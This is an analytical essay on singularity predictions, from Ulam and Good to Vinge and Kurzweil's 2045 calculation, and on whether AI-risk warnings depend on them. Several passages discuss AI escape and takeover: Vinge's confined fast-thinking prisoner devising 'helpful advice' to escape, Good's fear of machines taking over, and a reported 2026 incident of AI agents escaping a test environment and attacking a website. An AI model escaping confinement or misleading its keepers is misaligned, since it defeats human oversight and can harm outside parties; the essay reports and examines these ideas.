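# Singularity Predictions and Warnings of AI Risk

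## What the singularity and AI risk are, and how skeptics connect them

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people today to understand, usually because machines have surpassed human intelligence. The word dates from the 1950s. Science-fiction writers and futurists around Silicon Valley adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it by forecasting human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. Singularitarians are people who expect a singularity and think humanity should act to bring it about or make it go well.

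Over the same decades, a partly overlapping group of writers and researchers warned that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Skeptics often reply that these warnings are a more pessimistic version of the old singularity prediction and deserve the same distrust. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the old prediction was, and writers have used "singularity" to mean at least three different things.

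### Where the word comes from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word "singularity" into print in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, whose design underlies nearly all electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and changes in the way people live were speeding up. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

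The remark is one sentence, between von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and a paragraph on his sense of humour. Ulam did not date the conversation or say who chose the word "singularity", and the sentence contains no forecast or mention of thinking machines. Von Neumann never wrote about the idea, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil and his forerunners.

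Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, credits von Neumann with the insight that progress is exponential, meaning it multiplies by a constant factor in each period, but Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was more careful. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) judged that von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress and not the creation of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essential feature of the singularity.

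The idea of runaway acceleration predates the 1950s. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 after looking at how fast coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at zero. An exponential curve has no such point, since a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in any given year. Kurzweil concedes that growth will stay finite and will only look like a rupture to people with unenhanced brains. He also writes of a "knee" where the curve turns steep, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph.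 The shape of an exponential doesn't mark out any year as the singularity, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold and defend it.

### Three senses of "singularity"

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, Eden (2016) found three elements in every careful account of the singularity: acceleration, a break in human history, and superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Writers disagree about which element is central. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and one of the main voices warning of AI risk, sorted their views into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a stronger claim for each.

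Kurzweil belongs to the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that people expect too little change because they judge the future by how much they have lived through, while each advance in technology speeds up the next. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that keep doubling on a lake. When they cover less than 1 percent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings multiply the pads by 128 and fill the lake. The school's strong claim is that technology as a whole follows smooth curves like this, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including AI, will arrive.

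Vinge saw the singularity as an *event horizon*, after the boundary around a black hole past which no outside observer can see. On this view, minds smarter than humans would make the future different in kind from anything before it, and the strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Predicting where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move requires playing as well as Deep Blue, and the same applies to any mind smarter than one's own. But the chess example also shows a limit of the strong claim, since a spectator who can't predict a single move can still predict who will win.

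The statistician I. J. Good gave the remaining school its name, the *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the whole series adds up to ten improvements. If the average is 1.1, the series keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. The strong claim is that the average exceeds one, and that progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

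Researchers now study which feedback loops an intelligence explosion would require. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop might be enough by itself, or the explosion might need all three, in which case building factories would slow it down.

Yudkowsky complained that people mix these schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace Moore's law.

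People still confuse different meanings of "singularity." In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity" but described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which fits accelerating change and is hard to reconcile with Vinge's horizon.

For the argument about AI risk, the main difference between the schools is that only the accelerating change school has a method for predicting dates. An intelligence explosion could begin in 2030 or in 2300. Vinge did name a date, but he got it by extending the trend in computer hardware, which is the accelerating change school's method.

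### Transcendence

The movement that grew up around the word "singularity" wanted transcendence as well as a forecast. Transcendence meant escape from the limits of the human body and brain, by several routes. "We see this need for transcendence deeply built into humanity," said Max More in 1994. More was a founder of the Extropians, a futurist group named for its opposition to entropy. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces much of the later movement to the group's magazine and email list.

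One route was for humans to merge with machines. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that there would be no distinction between human and machine after the singularity. In a summary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that microscopic intelligent robots would work inside people's bodies and brains. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the mechanism is instead an interface that would connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud around 2045, according to Publishers Weekly's review.

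Another was greatly extended life. Kurzweil says that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever, and he corrected the host of Science Friday on this point. He uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the stage at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. He has said that diligent people will reach this stage by 2029.

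The most radical hope was to move minds to computers. Kurzweil thinks of a person as a kind of software that currently has no backup. He has kept fifty boxes of his late father's papers and belongings so that a future AI can build a convincing likeness from them.

Hopes like these lead critics to use religious language. Eden records the taunt "Rapture of the Nerds", which refers to the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. Yudkowsky had already mocked this usage as a spurious extra sense of "singularity", in which "crazy nerds" await some unspecified huge event.

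Eden thinks much of the trouble comes from using the word "singularity" for two scenarios. In one, people amplify their own intelligence and overcome disease and ageing. In the other, software outgrows its makers and threatens their existence. Kurzweil's hope of meeting his father again belongs to the first scenario, so a critic who refutes it has said little about the second. The two scenarios are not always separate, though. Vinge discussed both in one paper, and Kurzweil, despite his optimism, acknowledged that the singularity would also make people better able to act on their destructive inclinations.

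### AI risk, and two kinds of statement about it

In the debate between skeptics and their opponents, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a catastrophe of similar scale. Biased hiring software and automated fraud are real harms, but concern about them doesn't depend on a theory of the singularity.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a short statement on the danger of human extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science, signed it. Fisher and Severini note that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General cited the warnings as grounds for global governance of AI. Nearly all the serious authors Eden surveyed worry about a very capable system pursuing a goal that takes no account of human welfare, and reject the film plot in which machines come to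 hate people.

"Machines will surpass human intelligence by 2045" is a timeline forecast, while "If such a machine existed, it could escape human control" is a conditional claim. If no such machine exists by the end of 2045, the forecast has failed, but the conditional claim is neither confirmed nor refuted, because its condition was never met. Arguing against the conditional claim requires other evidence, for instance that people can reliably confine or direct a system more capable than themselves.

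Many texts contain both singularity predictions and warnings of AI risk. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out of any confinement. His prediction can be checked in a few years, but the result will have no bearing on his argument about confinement.

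The two do meet as soon as someone asks how likely a disaster is by a given date. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, the answer is a product:

P(disaster by 2045) = P(such AI by 2045) × P(disaster by 2045, given such AI by then)

If, for illustration, the machine has a 50 percent chance of being built by a given date and a 10 percent chance of causing disaster if built, the combined chance is 5 percent. A reader who doubts the timeline and lowers the first figure to 10 percent gets a combined chance of 1 percent, with the same view of what the machine would do. So a timeline forecast can greatly affect how urgent the danger is, even if the claim about what the machine would do once built does not depend on the forecast.

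### The skeptics' inference

Written out in steps, the skeptical argument runs:

1. Warnings of AI risk rest on singularity forecasts.
2. Singularity forecasts have been unreliable.
3. So warnings of AI risk deserve little credence.

"Rest on" in premise 1 could mean that the warnings grew out of the singularity forecasts historically or that they depend on them logically. The historical link is easy to document. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than most to spread the warnings, was active on the Extropians' email list as a graduate student. Logical dependence is harder to establish, because a skeptic would have to show that the main arguments for AI risk fail without the forecasts.

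Fisher and Severini argue for a position in between. Bostrom openly set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and took his dates from surveys of experts. But singularitarian thinking was common among AI researchers at the time, they argue, so the surveys probably reintroduced it under a more respectable name. They point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. This is evidence about who answered, not how they reached their dates, and it concerns only the timeline half of Bostrom's case. An argument for AI risk that doesn't depend on a date or runaway growth would undermine premise 1 most directly, as would a body of researchers who reject the singularity but still worry about AI risk.

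Testing premise 2 requires predictions with clear terms and fixed dates, checked once the dates have passed. Adams's prediction for 2025 and Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century count against the tradition. Kurzweil's 1990 forecast that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000 counts for it, since that happened in 1997. The dates of the most important forecasts, 2029, 2030 and 2045, have not yet passed.

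A fair score also needs a comparison, because forecasts of slowdown can fail too. Theodore Modis, a physicist and Kurzweil's long-standing critic, holds that growth levels off in S-shaped curves. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put American use today at about 92 percent. (Modis had called his figure notional, and this is a single case.)

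Other skeptics object that nobody can forecast technology that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. If he is right to stop there, forecasters cannot justify confident dates for superhuman AI or confident assurances that it will not come.

Even if both premises are true, the step to 3 also requires assuming that people who are bad at predicting dates are bad at judging consequences. Past warnings from the same circles that proved wrong would support this assumption. Ulam's obituary of von Neumann records one. Von Neumann had predicted the political events that led to the Second World War with remarkable accuracy, but after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong.

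If a forecaster has no skill, ignoring their forecast leaves whatever probability the other evidence supports, which may not be low. To justify "little credence", the skeptic must show either that there is no other evidence for the danger or that AI warnings belong to a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, in which nearly every prediction failed. Skeptics usually have in mind prophecies of the end of the world.

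## Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993: machines that improve themselves

I. J. Good, the statistician who named the intelligence explosion, broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the paper is a theory of how brains store memory and meaning. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up a single paragraph:

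1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

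### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Step 3 mostly holds. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it meets Good's definition. It can design machines better than they can, so it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. The exception is if that design is already close to the limit of what is possible.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the definition, which doesn't specify how large the later improvements will be or how long each will take. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) describes a version of Yudkowsky's chain reaction in which the gains shrink. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, the machine can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Walsh doubted an intelligence explosion would happen, but he still expected superhuman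 AI within 30 or 40 years. Later formal models of the loop address whether real gains shrink or grow.

Good also had to explain how human-level machines would lead to ultraintelligent ones. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had objected on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equal to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger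 and more economical one. He gave no evidence for these cost ratios, and the case for a short step from human-level AI to superintelligence depends on them.

The filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations tend to leave out the proviso in step 5, and Walsh's quotation stops just before it. Good didn't explain how to make a machine docile. The proviso is also partly circular, since people could trust a machine's advice about controlling it only if it were already docile.

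Good (1959) had been blunter in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM. He wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he more playfully valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant.

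### Good's dates

In the conclusions to his 1965 paper, which he described as primarily his own opinions, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both predictions were wrong, but the 1965 error was milder because he gave the outcome a probability of only a little over one half.

Good and Vinge did not derive their dates in these papers. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost around a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and he expected electronic components to run about a million times faster than neurons. He did not show how either figure led to 1978 or 2000.

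His guesses about design were much better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language with ease. Apart from the tiny radio transmitters he imagined linking the neurons, this is a fair outline of the leading AI systems of 2026. So skeptics can't conclude from a bad date that its author was wrong about everything else.

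None of the five steps includes a date, so the failed forecast doesn't refute Good's conditional claim. But it does offer a little evidence about step 4. Good apparently underestimated how hard it is to design intelligent machines, and the harder this is for people, the harder it may also be for the machines that take over the work.

### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's paragraph and widened its idea to cover several routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. All except the biological route depend largely on better hardware,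 and Vinge based his forecast on hardware's steady progress.

Vinge first predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The paper also shows how much such a date depends on the brain's computing power, which is uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. One minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than was generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not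 a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives a doubling time of 18 months for computing capacity. At that rate, hardware would close a thousandfold gap in ten doublings, or fifteen years, and match the brain in 2007, while a gap of ten billion would take 33 doublings, or about fifty years, until around 2042. Vinge also expected the software to need much trial and error after that.

No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, so the early end of Vinge's window held up. As of late 2026, the late end is about four years away. His looser phrase, "within thirty years", expired in 2023, but he had added the calendar dates because such phrases are ambiguous.

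It may still be hard to judge in 2031, after Vinge's window has closed, whether his prediction came true. AI systems already surpass nearly everyone at some tasks, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But Vinge was predicting something broader than success in one field, and he said its essence was an "intellectual runaway". His other routes to superhuman intelligence make the threshold even harder to define. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, so on a generous reading of the human-computer route, superhuman intelligence already existed twelve years before his window opened.

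Vinge named a sign that would indicate his forecast was wrong. If brains turned out to be much more powerful than computers, or machine minds were impossible, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Walsh judged in 2016 that Moore's law had held with reasonable accuracy since 1975. Hardware progress did not level off when Vinge said it might, which removes one reason to doubt his forecast but does not show that it is right.

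### Competition, confinement and extinction

Vinge called the singularity inevitable in 1983, but Fisher and Severini note that he then considered the process that would bring it about "not important". By 1993 he had a reason for thinking it inevitable. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it.

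Vinge's claim is about politics, and it could turn out false. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, endorsed slowing the pace of AI development. A slowdown that all the serious competitors kept to for years would be evidence against his claim, but the endorsements alone are not.

Good came to a similar view late in life. In 1962 he wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and supposed that an American and a Russian machine would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note to accompany an award, and Barrat later obtained the note from Good's former assistant. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction", and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

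The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping a superhuman machine safe by physically confining it and having people examine its results before using them. Vinge replied by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. One minute for the guards would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. Vinge conceded that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. Walsh uses the same example to argue against the singularity. The dog example does little to weaken Vinge's argument about the prisoner, who already has a human mind. But that argument depends on the enormous difference in speed, so a machine that thought at roughly human speed would need some other advantage.

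Drexler proposed instead to build rules into the machine, like the laws for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. He offered no evidence that safe rules would reduce ability so much. If they reduced it only slightly, his argument would fail, because a competitor would gain little by leaving them out.

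Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad" if people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity. Humanity might go physically extinct, and that was perhaps not the most frightening possibility. He also imagined human-equivalent minds serving as components in larger machines, much as people use animals. The same paper contains hopes of immortality and of humans becoming their own successors. Vinge had expected amplifying human intelligence to be the safer route, but he ended up unsure, because people evolved through a long history of deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

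### Which came first, the hope or the warning

Vinge's paper appeared twelve years before Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and Good wrote of extermination 46 years before that book, so it is hard to describe AI warnings as a darker version of Kurzweil's prediction. Turing was earlier still. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about the danger, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes him in 1951 expecting that at some stage machines would "take control".

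The order of events doesn't remove every reason to suspect the warnings. A skeptic can fairly say that Good and Vinge developed their forecasts and warnings together, in the same papers. But the arguments for danger don't depend on the dates, and Vinge's prison example requires only one very fast mind, not an intelligence explosion.

### What would count against a claim with no date

A skeptic may reply that a claim no observation could refute has no factual content. Good guessed 1978 and then the end of the century, and Vinge's limit is 2030. If the conditional claim remains unrefuted after every missed date, its supporters never have to give it up.

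Good's claim can be tested, though nobody has yet built the ultraintelligent machine needed to test it. The claim would be false if people built one, set it to work designing its successors, and saw no explosion. In 1962 Good wrote that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He would therefore be wrong if AI and the sciences kept progressing at their earlier pace for years after such a machine went to work.

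Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities, including machine design. If a machine failed to design better ones, supporters of his prediction could therefore say it was never ultraintelligent. To rule out that reply, a tester would have to set the threshold in advance using other work, such as physics, law and medicine, and then see how well the machine designed other machines.

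The test also needs something to measure. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a curve of "intelligence" proves little without an agreed unit. Growth rates in research or economic output are easier to compare. Felten, a skeptic, treats the singularity as a claim about growth rates, and objects that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment below the post. He wrote that the human population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. He expected growth to hit limits eventually, but asked whether it could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year first. If superhuman machines took over research and growth rates barely moved, the case for an explosion would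 be seriously weakened.

Weaker evidence against step 4 could appear long before anyone built an ultraintelligent machine, if AI systems took over more and more of AI research while each improvement became harder to find and overall progress did not speed up. Walsh made a similar argument in 2016, when deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but people still had to make every improvement to deep learning. His argument is weaker now that AI systems write much of the code at the companies that build them, and researchers have begun to measure how much this speeds up the work. Good himself admitted in 1962 that machines might hit a "ceiling", where they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed but mostly without inspiration, though he thought the odds were against it.

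The claims about danger are harder to test. Vinge's view of confinement would lose support if engineers repeatedly held systems that were trying to escape and were more capable than the people guarding them. So far the evidence comes from weaker machines. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI software. One company's confinement therefore failed against systems far less capable than the one Vinge imagined, but this doesn't show that better confinement is impossible. A full test would mean trying to confine a machine far more capable than its keepers, and if Vinge was right, they might not be able to recover from its escape.

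## How Kurzweil arrived at a singularity in 2045

Unlike Good and Vinge, Kurzweil published the calculation behind his date, so readers can check each step. He starts with the falling price of computing, compares computers with human brains, and arrives at a singularity in 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. People disagree about its cause. IBM's head of basic science thought the law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that it was part of a much older and wider pattern.

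Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing kept getting cheaper through every change of technology. The amount $1,000 would buy doubled every three years before 1950, every two years after that, and every year by 2001. Moore's law, which counts transistors, described only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional chips to take over.

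Kurzweil argues that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. As one technology levels off, another begins its own S-curve higher up, and together the curves trace an exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He attributes it to engineers using each generation of computers to design the next, and to cheaper computing attracting more money, which speeds up the next round.

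In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil turns these causes into equations. V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

More knowledge makes computers more powerful, and more powerful computers add to knowledge faster. The result is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, which gives a double exponential:

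W = W₀ exp(k e^(ct))

Here W₀, k and c are constants, and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

In the second equation, dW/dt = c₂V, Kurzweil assumes that twice as much computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast. If engineers make the easy discoveries first, the rate of discovery will less than double, and the first model will give growth slower than exponential. Kurzweil thinks his model is conservative, because innovations often multiply one another's effects.

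He also extends the law back over the whole of evolution. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions of years, and the World Wide Web took less than ten years. He estimates that the overall rate of progress now doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Ten decades at twice, four times and so on up to 1,024 times that rate do add up to roughly 20,000 years. But nobody has a unit for measuring progress from cells to the web, so the curve depends heavily on which events he chooses.

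Kurzweil doesn't think this evolutionary curve can date the singularity. In 2006 the writer Kevin Kelly criticized a chart of such events in *The Singularity Is Near*, citing a blogger who had extended its line past the present. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid". Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, and a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. He accepted extrapolation only on a linear time axis, and only where a technology is available to continue the growth, which leaves computing as the basis for his 2045 date.

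### From the price of computing to a date

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from Kurzweil's 2005 book. Computing power is measured in calculations per second.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that $1,000 buys in the early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | Extrapolated from measured prices |
| World spending on computing per year | Over $10¹¹ in 2005, $10¹² by 2030 | Estimated, then extrapolated |
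| Computing power of one human brain | 10¹⁶ | Estimated from models of parts of the brain |
| Computing power of all human brains | 10²⁶ | One brain times 10 billion people |
| Computing power that $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | Extrapolated, with the doubling time still shrinking |
| Level that counts as a singularity | Yearly production a billion times all human brains | Chosen by Kurzweil |
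| Enough computing power leads to intelligence | No figure | Assumed, with a separate argument about software |

In Kurzweil's projection, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. A year's spending of a trillion dollars, a billion times as much money, therefore buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys that much, so a year's spending buys a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

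The price of computing has to fall by a factor of a billion between those two dates. For that to happen, the amount of computing a dollar buys must double about 30 times in roughly 14 years, or at least once every six months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at one year. At that pace, computing would not reach the level he expected for the mid-2040s until the early 2060s.

His later figures show even slower growth. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023, when his price chart ends, would have given a factor of about 260,000. The actual increase corresponds to a doubling every sixteen months, which is also the period Kurzweil gives. If that pace continues, the 30 doublings will take 40 years and end in the early 2070s. His own price data therefore do not support his claim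 that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

The 2005 book is also inconsistent. Its appendix estimates that $1,000 will buy all humanity's computing power around 2049, not in the mid-2040s, and that yearly spending is already about a trillion dollars. Applying the appendix's price formula to a trillion-dollar budget gives a factor of about 25 million in 2045, well short of a billion.

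### One brain, in calculations per second

Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing capacity in 2001 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he had four estimates based on working models of brain regions, ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, and he used the highest.

One of the four came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the same method to forecast intelligent robots. In a 1998 article, Moravec compared the retina with robot vision programs. He estimated that the retina processes ten images of a million points each every second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions per point to detect edges and motion. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated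 that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines with that much power in the 2020s. His estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children* had been a tenth as high.

Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume. Kurzweil's appendix gives about 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces the important behaviour of every neuron and connection, a thousand times his main estimate. He argues that even large errors shift the date by only a few years. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year and a little over thirteen at one every sixteen months. So errors in the brain estimate matter less than whether growth keeps accelerating.

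### Why a billion, and why intelligence

Kurzweil expected that by the early 2030s people would be building as much computing power every year as all human brains have, but he did not think this would expand intelligence profoundly enough to be a singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the early 2030s would not already be disruptive, and suggests that building a billion times that much each year makes more sense as an upper limit on when something drastic should have happened. Choosing a different multiple can move the date by more than a decade, even if every other number stays the same.

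The calculation also does not match the event it is supposed to date. Kurzweil has said that the singularity will come when machine intelligence redesigns itself in such rapid cycles that unenhanced people cannot follow, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. But the calculation includes no estimate of how fast machines would redesign themselves, or how much computing power they would need to start.

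The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is from computing power to intelligence. He admitted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software matters even more. He argued mainly that researchers would get the software by working out how the brain produces intelligence. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of databases of brain measurements were both doubling about once a year, and that working models followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts notes that this shows software progress is fast in some sense, but not that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

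In 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to understand how the several hundred regions of the brain work "within about twenty years". Twenty years later, neuroscientists still cannot explain this. AI advanced anyway, mostly because engineers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had described a similar alternative in 2001, in which neural networks would learn from written documents. He was right that software would improve a great deal, but his main argument for why it would do so on his schedule failed.

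### Henry Adams's limit

Henry Adams made an earlier forecast of this kind. He based his law of acceleration on world coal output, which had doubled about every ten years since 1840. Output grew a little over tenfold between 1900 and 2025, whereas doubling every decade would have increased it several thousandfold.

Adams derived the year 2025 from the lengths of phases in the history of thought, not from coal. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about four would then bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would take 20 years and about four and a half, and the limit would fall around 2025.

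Adams and Kurzweil both started from a measured trend in one industry and extended it to thought in general. Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil extended it further, predicting that intelligence will eventually spread through the universe and reorganize matter to compute as well as possible. Kurzweil's case for 2045 is still much better than Adams's case for 2025. He has a century of price data, he gives a reason why progress in computing should speed up further progress, and he uses nothing as arbitrary as Adams's square root. But Adams's coal trend had also held for 60 years before it ended.

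### Ceilings, software and demand

Theodore Modis objects that the apparent exponential is only the early part of an S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart early on. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls below the exponential rate by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so at 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 percent slower. Few data sets are precise enough to show that difference. Modis's forecast for internet use proved too low, which shows how hard it is to locate a ceiling in advance, even for someone sure there is one.

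Kurzweil agrees that single technologies follow S-curves but replies that a new technology has always taken over. In 2001 he counted at least four such transitions in computing. Four is a small number to base a law on, and overall progress can still level off if the next technology comes late or adds less than the last. He puts the physical limits of computing beyond this century, but engineers could run into practical limits sooner. His data since 2005 show neither a ceiling nor the shrinking doubling time needed to reach a singularity in 2045.

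Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's step from hardware to intelligence. In a 2011 essay, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further, which they called the "complexity brake". The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that Kurzweil had confused collecting biological data with gaining biological insight, which can advance slowly even when the data doubles every year.

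Kurzweil answers that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. The design is in the genome, which he says compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes because so much of it repeats. The genome's size limits how long a description of the design needs to be, but a short description can still be very hard to work out. The genome also relies on cells to carry out its instructions and on years of experience to train the resulting brain.

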